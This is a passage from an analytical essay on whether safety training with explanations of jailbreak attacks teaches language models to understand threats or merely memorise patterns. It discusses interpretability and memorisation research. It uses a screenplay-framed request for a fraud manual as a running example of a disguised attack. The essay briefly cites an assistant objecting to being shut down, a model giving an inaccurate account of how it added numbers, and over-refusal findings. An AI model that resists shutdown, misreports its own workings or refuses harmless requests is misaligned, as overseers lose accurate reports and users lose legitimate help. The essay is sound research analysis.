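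The conclusion also doesn't follow from the third step, because replies that don't prove understanding can still be good evidence for it if the alternatives are unlikely enough. Block's table, by a rough estimate, would need far more storage than a model has. If a request has 50 words and there are ten plausible choices for each word, there are 10^50 possible requests. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, holds about 10^11 bits. It can store separate entries for at most a tiny fraction of the possible requests, so if it handles new ones correctly, it must be using something they have in common.

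The feature that attacks share could be as shallow as a fictional frame. In a trained model, the realistic alternative to understanding is a simple rule that happens to work on the test and takes little capacity to store. The model's behaviour can provide evidence against such a rule if the tester chooses cases where the rule and the real reason give different answers.

### Kinds of understanding and their internal marks

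If it matters how a model produces its answers, one needs to know what to look for inside it. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) propose three kinds of understanding, each indicated by different features of a model's internal workings. They base this on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks.

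The most basic kind is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects many different descriptions of one thing. The sign of this is a feature, which is a direction in the space of the model's internal activations that corresponds to that thing. The main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to mentions of it in several languages, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. The feature also affected what the model wrote. When the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge.

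An equivalent feature for threats would need to respond to usable instructions for fraud however a request was worded, stay inactive for the fraudster-scene request, and change the model's judgment when researchers changed its strength. A feature that responded to every mention of fraud would meet the first requirement but not the second.

The next kind of understanding, of the state of the world, links features to one another in a representation of how things are. Beckmann and Queloz rely on Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its developers withheld from training every game that began with a certain opening move, about a quarter of all possible games, and the model still made legal moves in them. Researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a model's activations, and could recover the state of every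 square on the board. When they edited the model's internal representation of the board, it chose moves that were legal only in the edited position. The corresponding test for a jailbreak would be to change the model's internal record of what the user is asking for, without changing the text, and check whether its judgment changes to match.

Principled understanding is the highest kind. A model has it when it replaces a collection of separate facts with a procedure that generates them. The clearest case is a small network trained to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, so that 55 + 71 = 13. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Inspection showed that it had learned to treat numbers as angles on a circle. To add *a* and *b*, it scores each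 possible answer *c* by a sum of the form

Σₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

over five values of *k*. Every term reaches its maximum when *c* is the correct answer, while wrong answers that score well for one value of *k* score badly for others. The researchers also switched off parts of the network at different stages of training. They found that the general method had formed gradually alongside the memorised answers, and that accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect only as the network discarded the memorised answers.

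This is a very clear example of a model moving from memorising to understanding, but it may be a poor guide to how models learn about threats. Modular addition has an exact rule that covers every case, whereas no formula covers every harmful request, and reasonable people disagree about many of them. A model is therefore more likely to develop features for particular dangers than a single compact procedure for recognising harm.

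Beckmann and Queloz warn that a large model is a "motley mix of mechanisms". Memorised text, crude shortcuts and more principled procedures operate at the same time and jointly shape the output. The two cite research on logical arguments in which a model had a circuit that tracked logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that responded to how plausible the premises sounded often overwhelmed it. Even Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal representation of the board near the end of a game, when simpler rules work well enough.

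An explanation-trained student could be mixed in the same way. It might have a feature that correctly detects that the fraudster-scene request contains no method, but also a stronger habit of refusing crime fiction. Both hypotheses would then be partly true, and in practice it would matter which mechanism controls the student's answer to a given request.

### Reasoning without understanding

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (2026), Kempt and Lavie defend a position between these hypotheses. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual means. Reasoning models imitate a person thinking aloud, use the text they have written to take the next step, and sometimes correct their mistakes. Because this produces new and correct results, they conclude that it is reasoning, even though it began as imitation. They think the popular description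 of language models as "stochastic parrots", which recombine words without regard to meaning, no longer fits, because a parrot does not learn anything from what it has just said.

They nevertheless deny that the models understand. In their view, the models lack common sense and contact with the world, which makes their reasoning brittle, so one wrong step can spoil everything after it and jailbreaks can easily mislead them. People do something similar when they apply a method they learned by copying and never fully grasped.

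If Kempt and Lavie are right, evidence that a student's trace affects its answer would not be enough to show that it understands the threat. The trace might be real reasoning, built from copied steps, that works on familiar disguises and fails on others. But their argument that models lack understanding is weaker than their argument that models reason. It relies on a demanding definition of understanding, one that requires mental states or representations, and the work on Othello-GPT suggests that at least some language models do represent the situations they describe. It also treats brittleness as a sign that understanding is absent, although brittleness comes in degrees. If understanding is a matter of ability, a reasoner who copes with more kinds of disguise understands more.

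### A working definition

For the purpose of judging explanation training, threat understanding can be defined as follows. A model understands a kind of threat to the extent that, in requests unlike its training examples, it can identify the aim, the route to harm and the concealment, keep its judgment when only the wording changes, change its judgment when one of those three things changes, and give an explanation that agrees with the judgment. Variations on the fraud-manual request illustrate the middle two abilities:

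| Object of understanding | A change that should make no difference | A change that should make a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The screenwriter becomes a novelist | The user wants to know how freelancers can spot the scheme |
| Route to harm | The speech becomes a poem | The speech no longer contains a method that would work |
| Concealment | The film becomes a video game | The story has nothing hidden behind it |

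Each ability comes in degrees, and a model may have more of it for fraud than for weapons. A good explanation is evidence of understanding, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient, as the examiner and the student show. Identifying something, as meant here, requires a correct judgment that depends on the thing itself, which excludes the cases of Block's table and the print-shop typeface. Behavioural tests and experiments on a model's internal states both provide evidence of that dependence.

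The definition leaves out consciousness. Searle came to present his argument as one about consciousness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who reject his link between understanding and consciousness can hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness. That debate does not affect whether a student model will recognise fraud disguised in a new way.

It also leaves out where the understanding came from. Philosophers disagree about whether a person can come to understand something by luck, for instance by misreading an inaccurate history book in a way that happens to correct its errors. The origin matters here because a student model may have understood fraud before it was trained on explanations of attacks. Only a comparison with the same model before that training, or with one trained on something else, could show what the explanations added.

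Finally, the definition does not require good intentions. The con artist meets every part of it, and so could a model that recognised the request as one for a fraud manual and wrote the monologue anyway.

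## What it means to memorise an explanation

A student who recites a textbook chapter on fraud has memorised it in the everyday sense. Researchers also use the word for at least three other things a language model might do instead of understanding. These fail on different prompts, so a test that rules out one kind of memorising may not rule out the others.

### Four kinds of memorising

The crudest kind of memorisation is verbatim recall, in which a model reproduces text from its training data. Given the fraud-manual request, the student would write out the teacher's trace word for word. It has ample room to store the traces, since AdvSafe's 1,000 traces come to about 205,000 tokens, or roughly 3.5 million bits, and the weights that LoRA adds at Shen and colleagues' settings can hold, by a rough count, more than 600 million bits. But a student with nothing except stored traces would have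 none for the fraudster-scene request. It would presumably write the scene, as it did before the training, so a correct answer there doesn't rule out rote learning. AdvSafe students do, however, refuse many attacks they never trained on, which counts against rote learning.

A model can also learn a template, a fixed form of words with slots to fill from the prompt. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) distinguishes templates from stored text, because a model with the right template can reproduce a sequence perfectly even if the sequence never appeared in its training data. The paper's templates are simple, such as sequences that count upwards or repeat. For attacks, a template might read "this is a (worrying) request wrapped in (a disguise), and the core harm is (a crime)", much like the opening that the AdvSafe student reused with two details changed. Both screenplay requests supply "film"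 and "fraud" for the slots, but the filled template is true of the request for a fraud manual and false of the request for a scene about a fraudster. Filling the harm slot with the nearest crime word takes little skill, but working out what the reply would let someone do is most of what understanding requires, even if the student reuses the rest of the sentence.

When a model relies on a shortcut, some feature that predicts the right answer in the training data, such as fiction combined with crime, triggers a refusal, and the model then writes a trace that gives reasons for it. The student that refuses the fraudster-scene request does this, and has to invent a hidden aim for the request. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models learn to associate a subject area with the grammatical patterns common in it, and that this association can override what a prompt means. Researchers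 have found shortcuts in refusal training too.

Finally, a model may learn many rules that each work for a small range of cases. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes language models doing sums with a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons favour answers that fall in a certain range or match a certain digit pattern, and no neuron carries out addition. A student's rules about fraud might include "refuse steps for setting up fake accounts" and "help with a scene about a character's feelings". Those two rules would handle both screenplay requests correctly, but the student would still fail on a type of fraud that none of its rules covered.

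### Training with and without an example

Verbatim recall has a precise measure. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorisation of a training example *x* as

mem(*x*) = E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*) | *x* ∈ *S*] − E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*) | *x* ∉ *S*]

Here *S* is a random subset of the training data, *A*(*S*) is the model trained on *S*, and *M* measures how well that model does on *x*. The score is the expected performance on *x* when *S* includes *x*, minus the expected performance when it does not. The subtraction removes whatever a model would have learned about *x* from the rest of the data.

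Zhang and colleagues estimated it by training 400 small language models on each of three text collections. Each model saw a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models trained on any given document and about 300 did not. They used the share of tokens predicted correctly as *M*. A news item printed in capital letters scored 0.65, and a report of a particular school dispute scored 0.28. An article about stock options scored 0.04. A website had produced it from a template, changing only the company and the figures.

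Because templated text scores low, this measure is poor at detecting explanatory patterns. AdvSafe's traces all follow the same steps, so if one is removed, the other 999 still teach the pattern and the student's performance barely changes. A student that understood the threat would also do well without that trace. A score near zero is therefore evidence against verbatim recall, but it can't distinguish between templates, shortcuts and understanding. Even the evidence against recall should be treated with caution, because Zhang and colleagues also found low scores for the hardest texts, which models failed to learn even when trained on them. A high score isn't always a bad sign either. If only one trace explains how a certain fraud works, that trace would score high even if the student understood it, because a student trained without it wouldn't learn the explanation.

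Leaving out whole groups of attacks would be more informative. One could train some students without attacks framed as fiction and others without attacks about fraud, then give both groups the fraud-manual request. If the students trained without fiction fail and those trained without fraud succeed, the students that succeeded relied mostly on recognising the disguise. The opposite result would suggest that the students had learned something about fraud. If both groups succeed, the ability may have come from the model's original training, or from a general suspicion that any of the attacks could have taught.

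Estimating counterfactual memorisation would take little compute. *TRAP* (2026) points out that two models trained on a random split of the data already give an unbiased, though noisy, estimate, and even 400 AdvSafe students would need at most 400 GPU-hours to train. Shen and colleagues varied the amount of data but not its make-up. They found that 250 examples were enough to reduce attack success substantially, which suggests that students mostly learn what the examples have in common.

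### Rules that fit the same training data

A model may learn features that the examples share but that don't make them harmful. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, gave this problem its usual name, shortcut learning. The paper defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. In one of its examples, a system that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays did badly on images from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible in the scans, and some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

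The underlying difficulty is underspecification, a term popularised by *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). Many predictors fit the training data equally well but differ on other inputs, so the data alone can't determine which one training will produce.

A toy example shows how large the problem is. It reuses *f* (a fictional frame) and *m* (a workable method, now for any kind of harm) from the map of the fraud-manual request, and adds *k*, which is 1 if a prompt names a crime. A keyword rule refuses when *k* = 1, a framing rule when *f* = 1, and a harm rule when *m* = 1. Suppose the harm rule always gives the correct response.

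| Prompt | Keyword rule | Framing rule | Harm rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the fraud-manual request | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Training: a role-play in which a hacker teaches password theft | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Training: a recipe for bread | Help | Help | Help |
| Training: a summary of a train timetable | Help | Help | Help |
| New: the fraudster-scene request | Refuse | Refuse | Help |
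| New: how freelancers can spot a scam | Refuse | Help | Help |
| New: a plain request for a scam method | Refuse | Help | Refuse |
| New: a film speech that teaches the scam without naming a crime | Help | Refuse | Refuse |

All three rules get every training prompt right. On the four new prompts, the keyword rule gets one right, the framing rule two and the harm rule all four.

Many other rules also fit the training data. Three yes-or-no features give eight combinations, and a rule can assign "refuse" or "help" to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The training prompts cover only two combinations, the one where every feature is present and the one where none is, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit them perfectly. Each of the four new prompts in the table tests a different combination and halves that number, leaving four rules. Under two of these, the model would help with a harmful method requested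 in innocent words and without a story, a combination that isn't tested. AdvSafe's attack-only training data would leave even more possible rules, including one that refuses everything.

Real prompts have far more than three features, and no test can cover every combination. Among the rules that fit, training favours whichever is easiest to learn given what the model already knows. For a small network trained from scratch, that would probably be the keyword rule. A large model that has been trained on a lot of text about fraud may already represent the harm, and the harm rule could then be just as easy to learn. The toy example can't show which of these two models an explanation-trained student resembles.

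### Tracing an explanation to its training examples

Another approach is to take one explanation that the student has written and ask which training examples are responsible for it. This is training-data attribution. Its best-known tool, the influence function, estimates what would happen if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining the model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, write the influence of an example *z* on some measure *f* of the model's output as

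*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights. The last term, the gradient of the loss on *z*, gives the direction in which training on *z* would push the weights. *H* describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves, and its inverse shrinks any push that the rest of the data would resist. The first term measures how the output would respond to the change. If *f* is the log-probability of an explanation, a positive score means that more weight on *z* would make that explanation more likely.

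Grosse and colleagues applied this to a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but were mostly unrelated to it in meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passages shared few words with the reply but had a common theme of wanting to go on living. One was about a spaceship's computer that doesn't want its crew to leave, and another was about a man close to death in a desert. This is some evidence that larger models draw on more abstract content. However, reversing the order of two key phrases reduced influence almost to zero, so wording still mattered a great deal.

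Some of the apparent dependence on wording may come from the method. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) examined a malicious answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions picked out training data about legal terms and tax relief. When the researchers instead traced the activity of an internal direction associated with evil behaviour, they found data about criminality and conspiracy theories. This is partly expected, because they chose the concept beforehand. But they also retrained models without the highest-ranked examples, and the bad behaviour fell more when the concept-based method had ranked them.

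In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues ran a cleaner check on small models. They removed every sentence with a certain property from the training data, confirmed that a model trained on the rest did not learn the property, and tested whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences. For one grammatical construction, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences had the property. For reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, and a plain word-matching search did far better. Influence functions also did poorly on facts. On Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things that a fact connected, such as Paris without France.

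Most of the grammatical misses were partly relevant, and such indirect evidence can matter. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) found that deleting the most influential indirect examples reduced accuracy more than deleting the same number at random. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), however, reports that the method performed poorly on a range of tasks and attributes earlier successes largely to the choice of cases.

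Two studies bring attribution closer to safety training. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) estimates how single training examples change the link between a model's internal features and its refusals. One example, a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog, strengthened the link between refusal and violent scenes, as expected, but also the link between refusal and a feature for mundane creative editing. A side effect like this could make a student refuse the fraudster-scene request. The result is tentative because the paper's simplified account of the model correctly predicted whether it would refuse a harmful prompt only 67.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common outcome.

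Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested whether training examples with high influence scores affect a model as those scores predict. In a 7-billion-parameter model, deleting the examples scored as most helpful for refusal lowered its safety score on HarmBench from 0.841 to 0.825, while deleting random examples lowered it to 0.806. Replacing the responses in those influential examples with refusals had a much larger effect, raising the score on harmful WildJailbreak prompts from 0.792 to 0.880, whereas the same change to random examples left it at 0.795. (The score on XSTest fell by half, a sign of over-refusal.) So influence scores seem to find prompts where a different response would change the model, not necessarily responses that taught it something. If a trace about fraud ranked highly for a student's explanation, that would be weak evidence that the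 student had learned from the trace's content.

None of these studies traces explanations of attacks back to training examples, but Sindlinger and colleagues' method suggests a way to do it. They subtract an example's influence on an incorrect sentence from its influence on a nearly identical correct one. For the request about anonymous threats, one could make the same comparison between two explanations that differ only in the harm they name, intimidation in one and fraud in the other. Because both use the same template, its influence should largely cancel. If the top-ranked examples concerned intimidation in many disguises and in different words, the student would probably have learned something about that harm from them. If they shared only the word "threat", the result would mean little, because the method often favours matching words. If no training example stood out, the student's knowledge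 might come from its original training, which an attribution limited to the 1,000 AdvSafe examples would miss.

### Whether the two hypotheses exclude each other

Local rules have counted as memorising so far, but a student with enough of them might understand threats, depending on whether the rules concern the harm. "Steps for opening accounts under false names help people commit fraud" is a narrow rule, but it describes a route to harm. A student with many such rules, which also worked in combination, would recognise most frauds however someone phrased the request, and would stop objecting when the method was removed. It would meet the working definition of threat understanding for those frauds. A human fraud examiner may work in much the same way. Rules like "a screenplay with a ban on disclaimers is an attack" would not add up to understanding, however many the student had, because none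 of them concerns the harm.

Understanding does seem to require a grasp of how things connect, of the kind Grimm's dependence map describes, and a set of separate rules lacks these connections. But we don't need a sharp line between understanding and memorising to account for this, because the missing connection shows up as a missing ability. A student that doesn't represent what fake accounts and false promises have in common will fail on a new fraud that uses neither, so it understands less than a student that can handle that fraud.

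A model could also fit both hypotheses at once. For example, a student model could detect the fraud itself but report it in the teacher's phrases, just as a doctor who writes every discharge letter from the same template may still have diagnosed each patient properly. Anyone who compared only the traces would take such a student for a memoriser.

The judgment itself can be mixed as well. Take a simple version of the student that can detect a fraud method but also has a habit of refusing crime fiction. It refuses whenever

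2*m* + *f* + *k* ≥ 2

This student refuses any prompt that contains a workable method of harm, whatever the wording. It also refuses any prompt that combines a crime with a fiction, including the fraudster-scene request. It fits all the training prompts in the table and gives the right response to seven of the eight possible combinations. The student does more than match patterns, since it catches every harmful request in the example, including those with no suspicious wording. But its refusals do not show understanding, because it would refuse a prompt containing both a crime and a fiction whether or not there was any harm to find.

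## Explaining a danger and recognising one

The mixed student just described would do very well on a test that only asked for explanations of attacks, and the test would not reveal its mistake about the fraudster-scene request. People who can explain a danger can usually also recognise one, so examiners who hear a good explanation seldom check further. Research on other subjects suggests that language models need the further check.

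### Why exams work for people

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts from how people misunderstand things. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write bad haikus. Because both errors come from the same mistake, a teacher can catch it with very few questions.

To make this precise, let *X* be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of it. An interpretation is a function *f*: *X* → {0, 1} that marks each string as a valid or invalid use of the concept. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct, and *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that a person might hold. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of strings for which the following is true:

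if *f* ∈ *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

In other words, a person who gets every keystone question right must have the whole concept right. This holds only because *F*ₕ is small. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, its interpretation might agree with *f*\* on all of *S* and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. Each string that the model gets wrong in this way is a potemkin.

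In their main example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked, it correctly said that the two words don't rhyme. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, a co-author, suggests that such failures surprise people because we naturally assume that something that talks and writes as we do must have a mental model of the world like ours.

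### Good definitions and poor use

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They treated a correct definition as the keystone test of understanding. Each model defined every concept, then tried to use it by classifying examples as true or false instances, generating new instances under set constraints, and editing examples so that they became or stopped being instances.

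The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate is how often they failed the other tasks on concepts they had defined correctly. It was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing, but these figures are on different scales. Guessing gets half of the classification questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on that task to make 1 mean no better than chance. The models therefore misclassified about 27.5% of the examples. They failed 40% of the time at generating and editing, so they were worse at producing and repairing examples than at recognising them.

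A further test measured incoherence. Nine models wrote true and false examples of each concept, then judged them in a separate query. On the doubled scale, GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning it disagreed with itself about 32% of the time. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. An automated procedure, in which each model wrote new questions on a topic, answered them and graded the answers, gave a rate of 0.62 across models. Here o3-mini did no better than average, possibly because the models also had to grade answers containing a subtle, deliberate error, which may be harder to spot than a bad rhyme.

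The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the benchmark on their successors. The closest newer test is *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), which uses problems about where competing sellers should locate. On one group of tasks, without special prompting, GPT-4.1-mini stated the right answer in 29.6% of cases and acted correctly in none, while GPT-5-mini stated it in 37.0% and acted correctly in 18.5%. One change to the prompting brought both of GPT-5-mini's rates to 25.9%, and the paper describes the gap as closed. But it still reports a gap of 14.8%, apparently because the model stated the right answer in some cases and acted correctly in different ones. Both models are small, and neither stated the right answer often enough to pass a keystone test, so this is weak evidence about current models.

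*LegalScope* (2026) tests whether success in legal exams carries over to cases, and it describes a failure more relevant to explanation training. One task was to defend a court's refusal to order a second expert appraisal in a medical dispute. The weaker answers cited relevant rules but added defects or medical facts that were not in the case record. A student model that has learned the rules about disguised harm could likewise apply them to a hidden aim it has made up.

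### How much the gap proves

The claim that people don't fail in this way is the weakest part of the argument. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions and standard problems to pass exams. A student who can recite the textbook on fraud but misses fraud in every case file would be a human potemkin. If such students exist, a definition is not a keystone, and the models' failures are more like human failures than they seem.

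Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this. They ran a simulation in which, to pass, a model had to define the concept and classify several examples correctly. This improved its performance on further questions only modestly. But the standard was strict, because a model counted as understanding a concept only if it then answered ten more questions correctly. A model with an independent 90% chance of getting each question right would manage that for only about 35% of concepts.

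The LessWrong post also criticises the lack of a human baseline, and the reply to this is weak. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they chose the examples for that purpose. Some of the tasks look hard for anyone, such as one that asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses). Two models failed every generation task in game theory, perhaps partly because of such constraints. Game theory also accounted for 630 of the 791 edits, so the editing rate mostly reflects one subject.

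The labels for psychological biases are often debatable. Experts decided by majority vote whether the writers of 40 Reddit posts showed particular biases. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified about 41% of these examples, compared with about 9% of the game theory examples, which have exact answers. Some of that difference may reflect disagreement with the experts rather than error.

(The post's complaint that doubling inflates the results is fair only for some of them. Its author halved the generation and editing rates as well, which Mancoridis and colleagues had never doubled, and so arrived at figures of 20% that should be 40%. Even with those lower figures, the post accepts that people would probably do better.)

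A more basic disagreement is whether a potemkin shows that understanding is absent. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, point out that GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and spot the bad rhyme, so it had some of what it needed. They argue that a model may use different mechanisms to explain a task and to perform it. When Claude added 36 and 59, for instance, it said that it had carried the one, which is a sound method but not the one it had used. Researchers who examined its computation found that one pathway had estimated the sum while another had worked out the last digit.

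On this view, a model may answer wrongly because it lacks the relevant mechanism, fails to activate it or applies it badly, or because a less reliable mechanism overrides it. Vafa and others trained a small model on taxi routes through Manhattan. The model produced impossible turns, and they concluded that it was far from recovering the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later found an accurate map inside the model. It made errors because it lost track of the taxi's position on unusual routes.

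Queloz and Beckmann therefore distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from its hold, which is how reliably that understanding controls what the model does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, takes the compatible view that models' understanding in use is real but uneven. For example, GPT-4 deciphered a simple code 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. Definitions of familiar concepts are also likely text, which may help explain why models produce them so reliably. Explanation training makes accounts of hidden harmful aims likely text too.

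This makes a potemkin rate less informative about what a model contains, but it matters just as much to anyone relying on the model. A student that has a correct representation of fraud but seldom uses it will still misjudge requests.

### Measuring the gap for attacks

The measure is fairly easy to apply to attacks. A tester first checks that the student explains the fraud-manual request correctly. The student then judges 40 related requests. Half of them ask for usable fraud instructions, and both halves include stories, plain questions and bans on disclaimers. If the student misjudges 10 of the 40, its error rate is 25% and its scaled potemkin rate is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, halfway between perfect judgment and guessing.

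The two groups must be the same size. Suppose 36 of the requests were harmful and 4 were harmless. A student that called everything harmful would make 4 mistakes, and its scaled rate of 0.2 would look good. On the balanced set, the same student's scaled rate would be 1.

Of the imaginary students from earlier sections, the one that refuses whenever a request combines fiction with a ban on disclaimers is wrong on four of the eight combinations of features. Its scaled error rate is therefore 1, no better than guessing. The mixed student is wrong on one of the eight, so its rate is 0.25. A tester should still look at the errors themselves, because a student that misses 10 real frauds gets the same rate as one that wrongly flags 10 harmless scenes as fraud.

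Unlike the models in the original experiment, explanation-trained students have practised the answer that the tester would use as the keystone, so that answer is a poor sample of what they know. A correct explanation from them should therefore count for less than usual as evidence of understanding, and success in using the explanation should count for more.

Editing is perhaps the most revealing of the three tasks, but testers can safely ask a model only to make a harmful request harmless, because the reverse would amount to asking it to write an attack. A tester could give the student the fraud-manual request and ask for the smallest change that would keep the scene useful to the screenwriter without helping a criminal. A student that understands the threat should remove the demand for a working method and keep the film, the consultant and the apprentice. A student that has only learned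 a pattern of explanation might remove the film or allow disclaimers and leave the demand in place.

Unlike a refusal, the edit shows which part of the request the student treats as dangerous. The scene must remain useful, because otherwise a student could pass by replacing the whole request with a question about the weather. Someone other than the student should judge the result. To test for incoherence as well, the tester could show the student the edited request in a new conversation and ask whether it is harmful.

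### Judging answers instead of requests

Verification, which means judging whether a given answer to a given prompt is safe, also lets the tester keep the prompt fixed and change only the answer. One answer to the fraud-manual request might explain a working scheme, another might be a menacing monologue with no method, and a third might be a refusal. The film, the crime and the ban on disclaimers in the prompt stay the same, so a student that reacts only to those features will give every answer the same verdict.

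Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, asked whether safety training improves this ability. They collected untrained reasoning models' answers to WildJailbreak prompts and had another model label each answer safe or unsafe. Models with different kinds of training then judged the same answers with a list of safety concerns in front of them. Zhang and colleagues scored the judgments by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of answers called unsafe that are unsafe) with recall *R* (the share of unsafe answers that the model catches):

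F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

The table gives the scores as percentages for three DeepSeek reasoning models. SInternal is the researchers' own method.

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 62.4 | 63.8 | 60.4 |
| None | 48.4 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| STAR-1 | 32.2 | 59.3 | 53.9 |
| Reinforcement learning for safe answers | 54.7 | 64.7 | 73.4 |
| SInternal | 85.9 | 89.0 | 89.3 |

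STAR-1 made all three models worse at this task. The smallest scored 32.2, which means it caught only about a fifth of the unsafe answers at any plausible level of precision. This looks like potemkin understanding, since the model had learned to write policy-based reasons for refusing but still judged most harmful answers safe. Part of the decline may come from training on a fixed style of response, which can make a model worse at following an unfamiliar instruction, such as one to end with a verdict in set words.

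SInternal trains a model only on verification. The model first writes eight answers to each of roughly 3,900 prompts, about half of them harmful. Claude Sonnet 4 then reviews the answers, checking whether the prompt misled the model and whether acting on the answer could cause real harm. These two questions closely match what earlier sections called the concealment and the route to harm. When a harmful prompt draws both safe and unsafe answers, Zhang and colleagues keep one of each. They keep a single answer for each harmless prompt. The model then trains on about 6,000 examples with a loss of −log p(*c* | *S*, *x*, *y*), where *c* is Claude's critique and verdict, *S* the list of safety concerns, *x* the prompt and *y* the answer. This loss does not reward the model for refusing.

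The F1 scores of 85.9 to 89.3 are less impressive than they seem. If random guessing means tossing a coin, its recall is one half and its precision is the share *p* of answers that are unsafe, so its F1 is *p*/(*p* + 0.5). The reported scores for random guessing then imply that about 83%, 88% and 76% of the answers in the three test sets were unsafe. A model that called every answer unsafe would score 2*p*/(1 + *p*), or roughly 91, 94 and 87. Two of the three SInternal models score below that and the third scores slightly above it. They probably did not call everything unsafe, because more than half of their training examples were probably labelled "safe". But F1 does not count safe answers that are correctly identified, so these scores can't establish that the models distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones. A balanced set and the scaled potemkin rate would have been a better test.

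Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the critiques that the SInternal models trained on, and it also supplied the labels for this table. Those models may have learned some of Claude's standards, which would raise their scores without making them better judges of harm. The poor results of ordinary safety training are better supported, because an earlier run with labels from Llama Guard produced similar ones. In that run, the 8-billion-parameter model again became worse at verification as its safety training went on, and the smallest model stayed near chance.

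### From judging to behaving

More strikingly, training on verdicts changed how the models responded to attacks. The table shows attack success rates for the largest model, including versions that Zhang and colleagues trained without the written critique or without the verdict. Fortress is a collection of prompts about national security and other high-stakes risks.

| Training | StrongREJECT | Fortress | WildJailbreak |
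|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 52.6% | 44.4% |
| STAR-1 | 0.6% | 28.2% | 18.4% |
| SInternal | 0.6% | 19.2% | 6.8% |
| SInternal without the critique | 2.9% | 46.8% | 22.4% |
| SInternal without the verdict | 7.3% | 18.8% | 7.6% |

The SInternal model also answered 98.0% of the harmless XSTest prompts, so it did not get these results by refusing everything that sounded dangerous. On Hills's account of understanding, a grasp of reasons should carry over from one task to another, and here practice in criticising answers carried over to writing them.

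The comparison with STAR-1 is not quite even. SInternal used about three times as many examples and a different teacher, and some of its prompts came from WildJailbreak, the source of one of the tests. Fortress doesn't have this overlap, and SInternal leads there by about nine points. Zhang and colleagues also report that their method, using half of its data, beat training on the full set of expert answers, so the number of examples is a less likely explanation for the lead.

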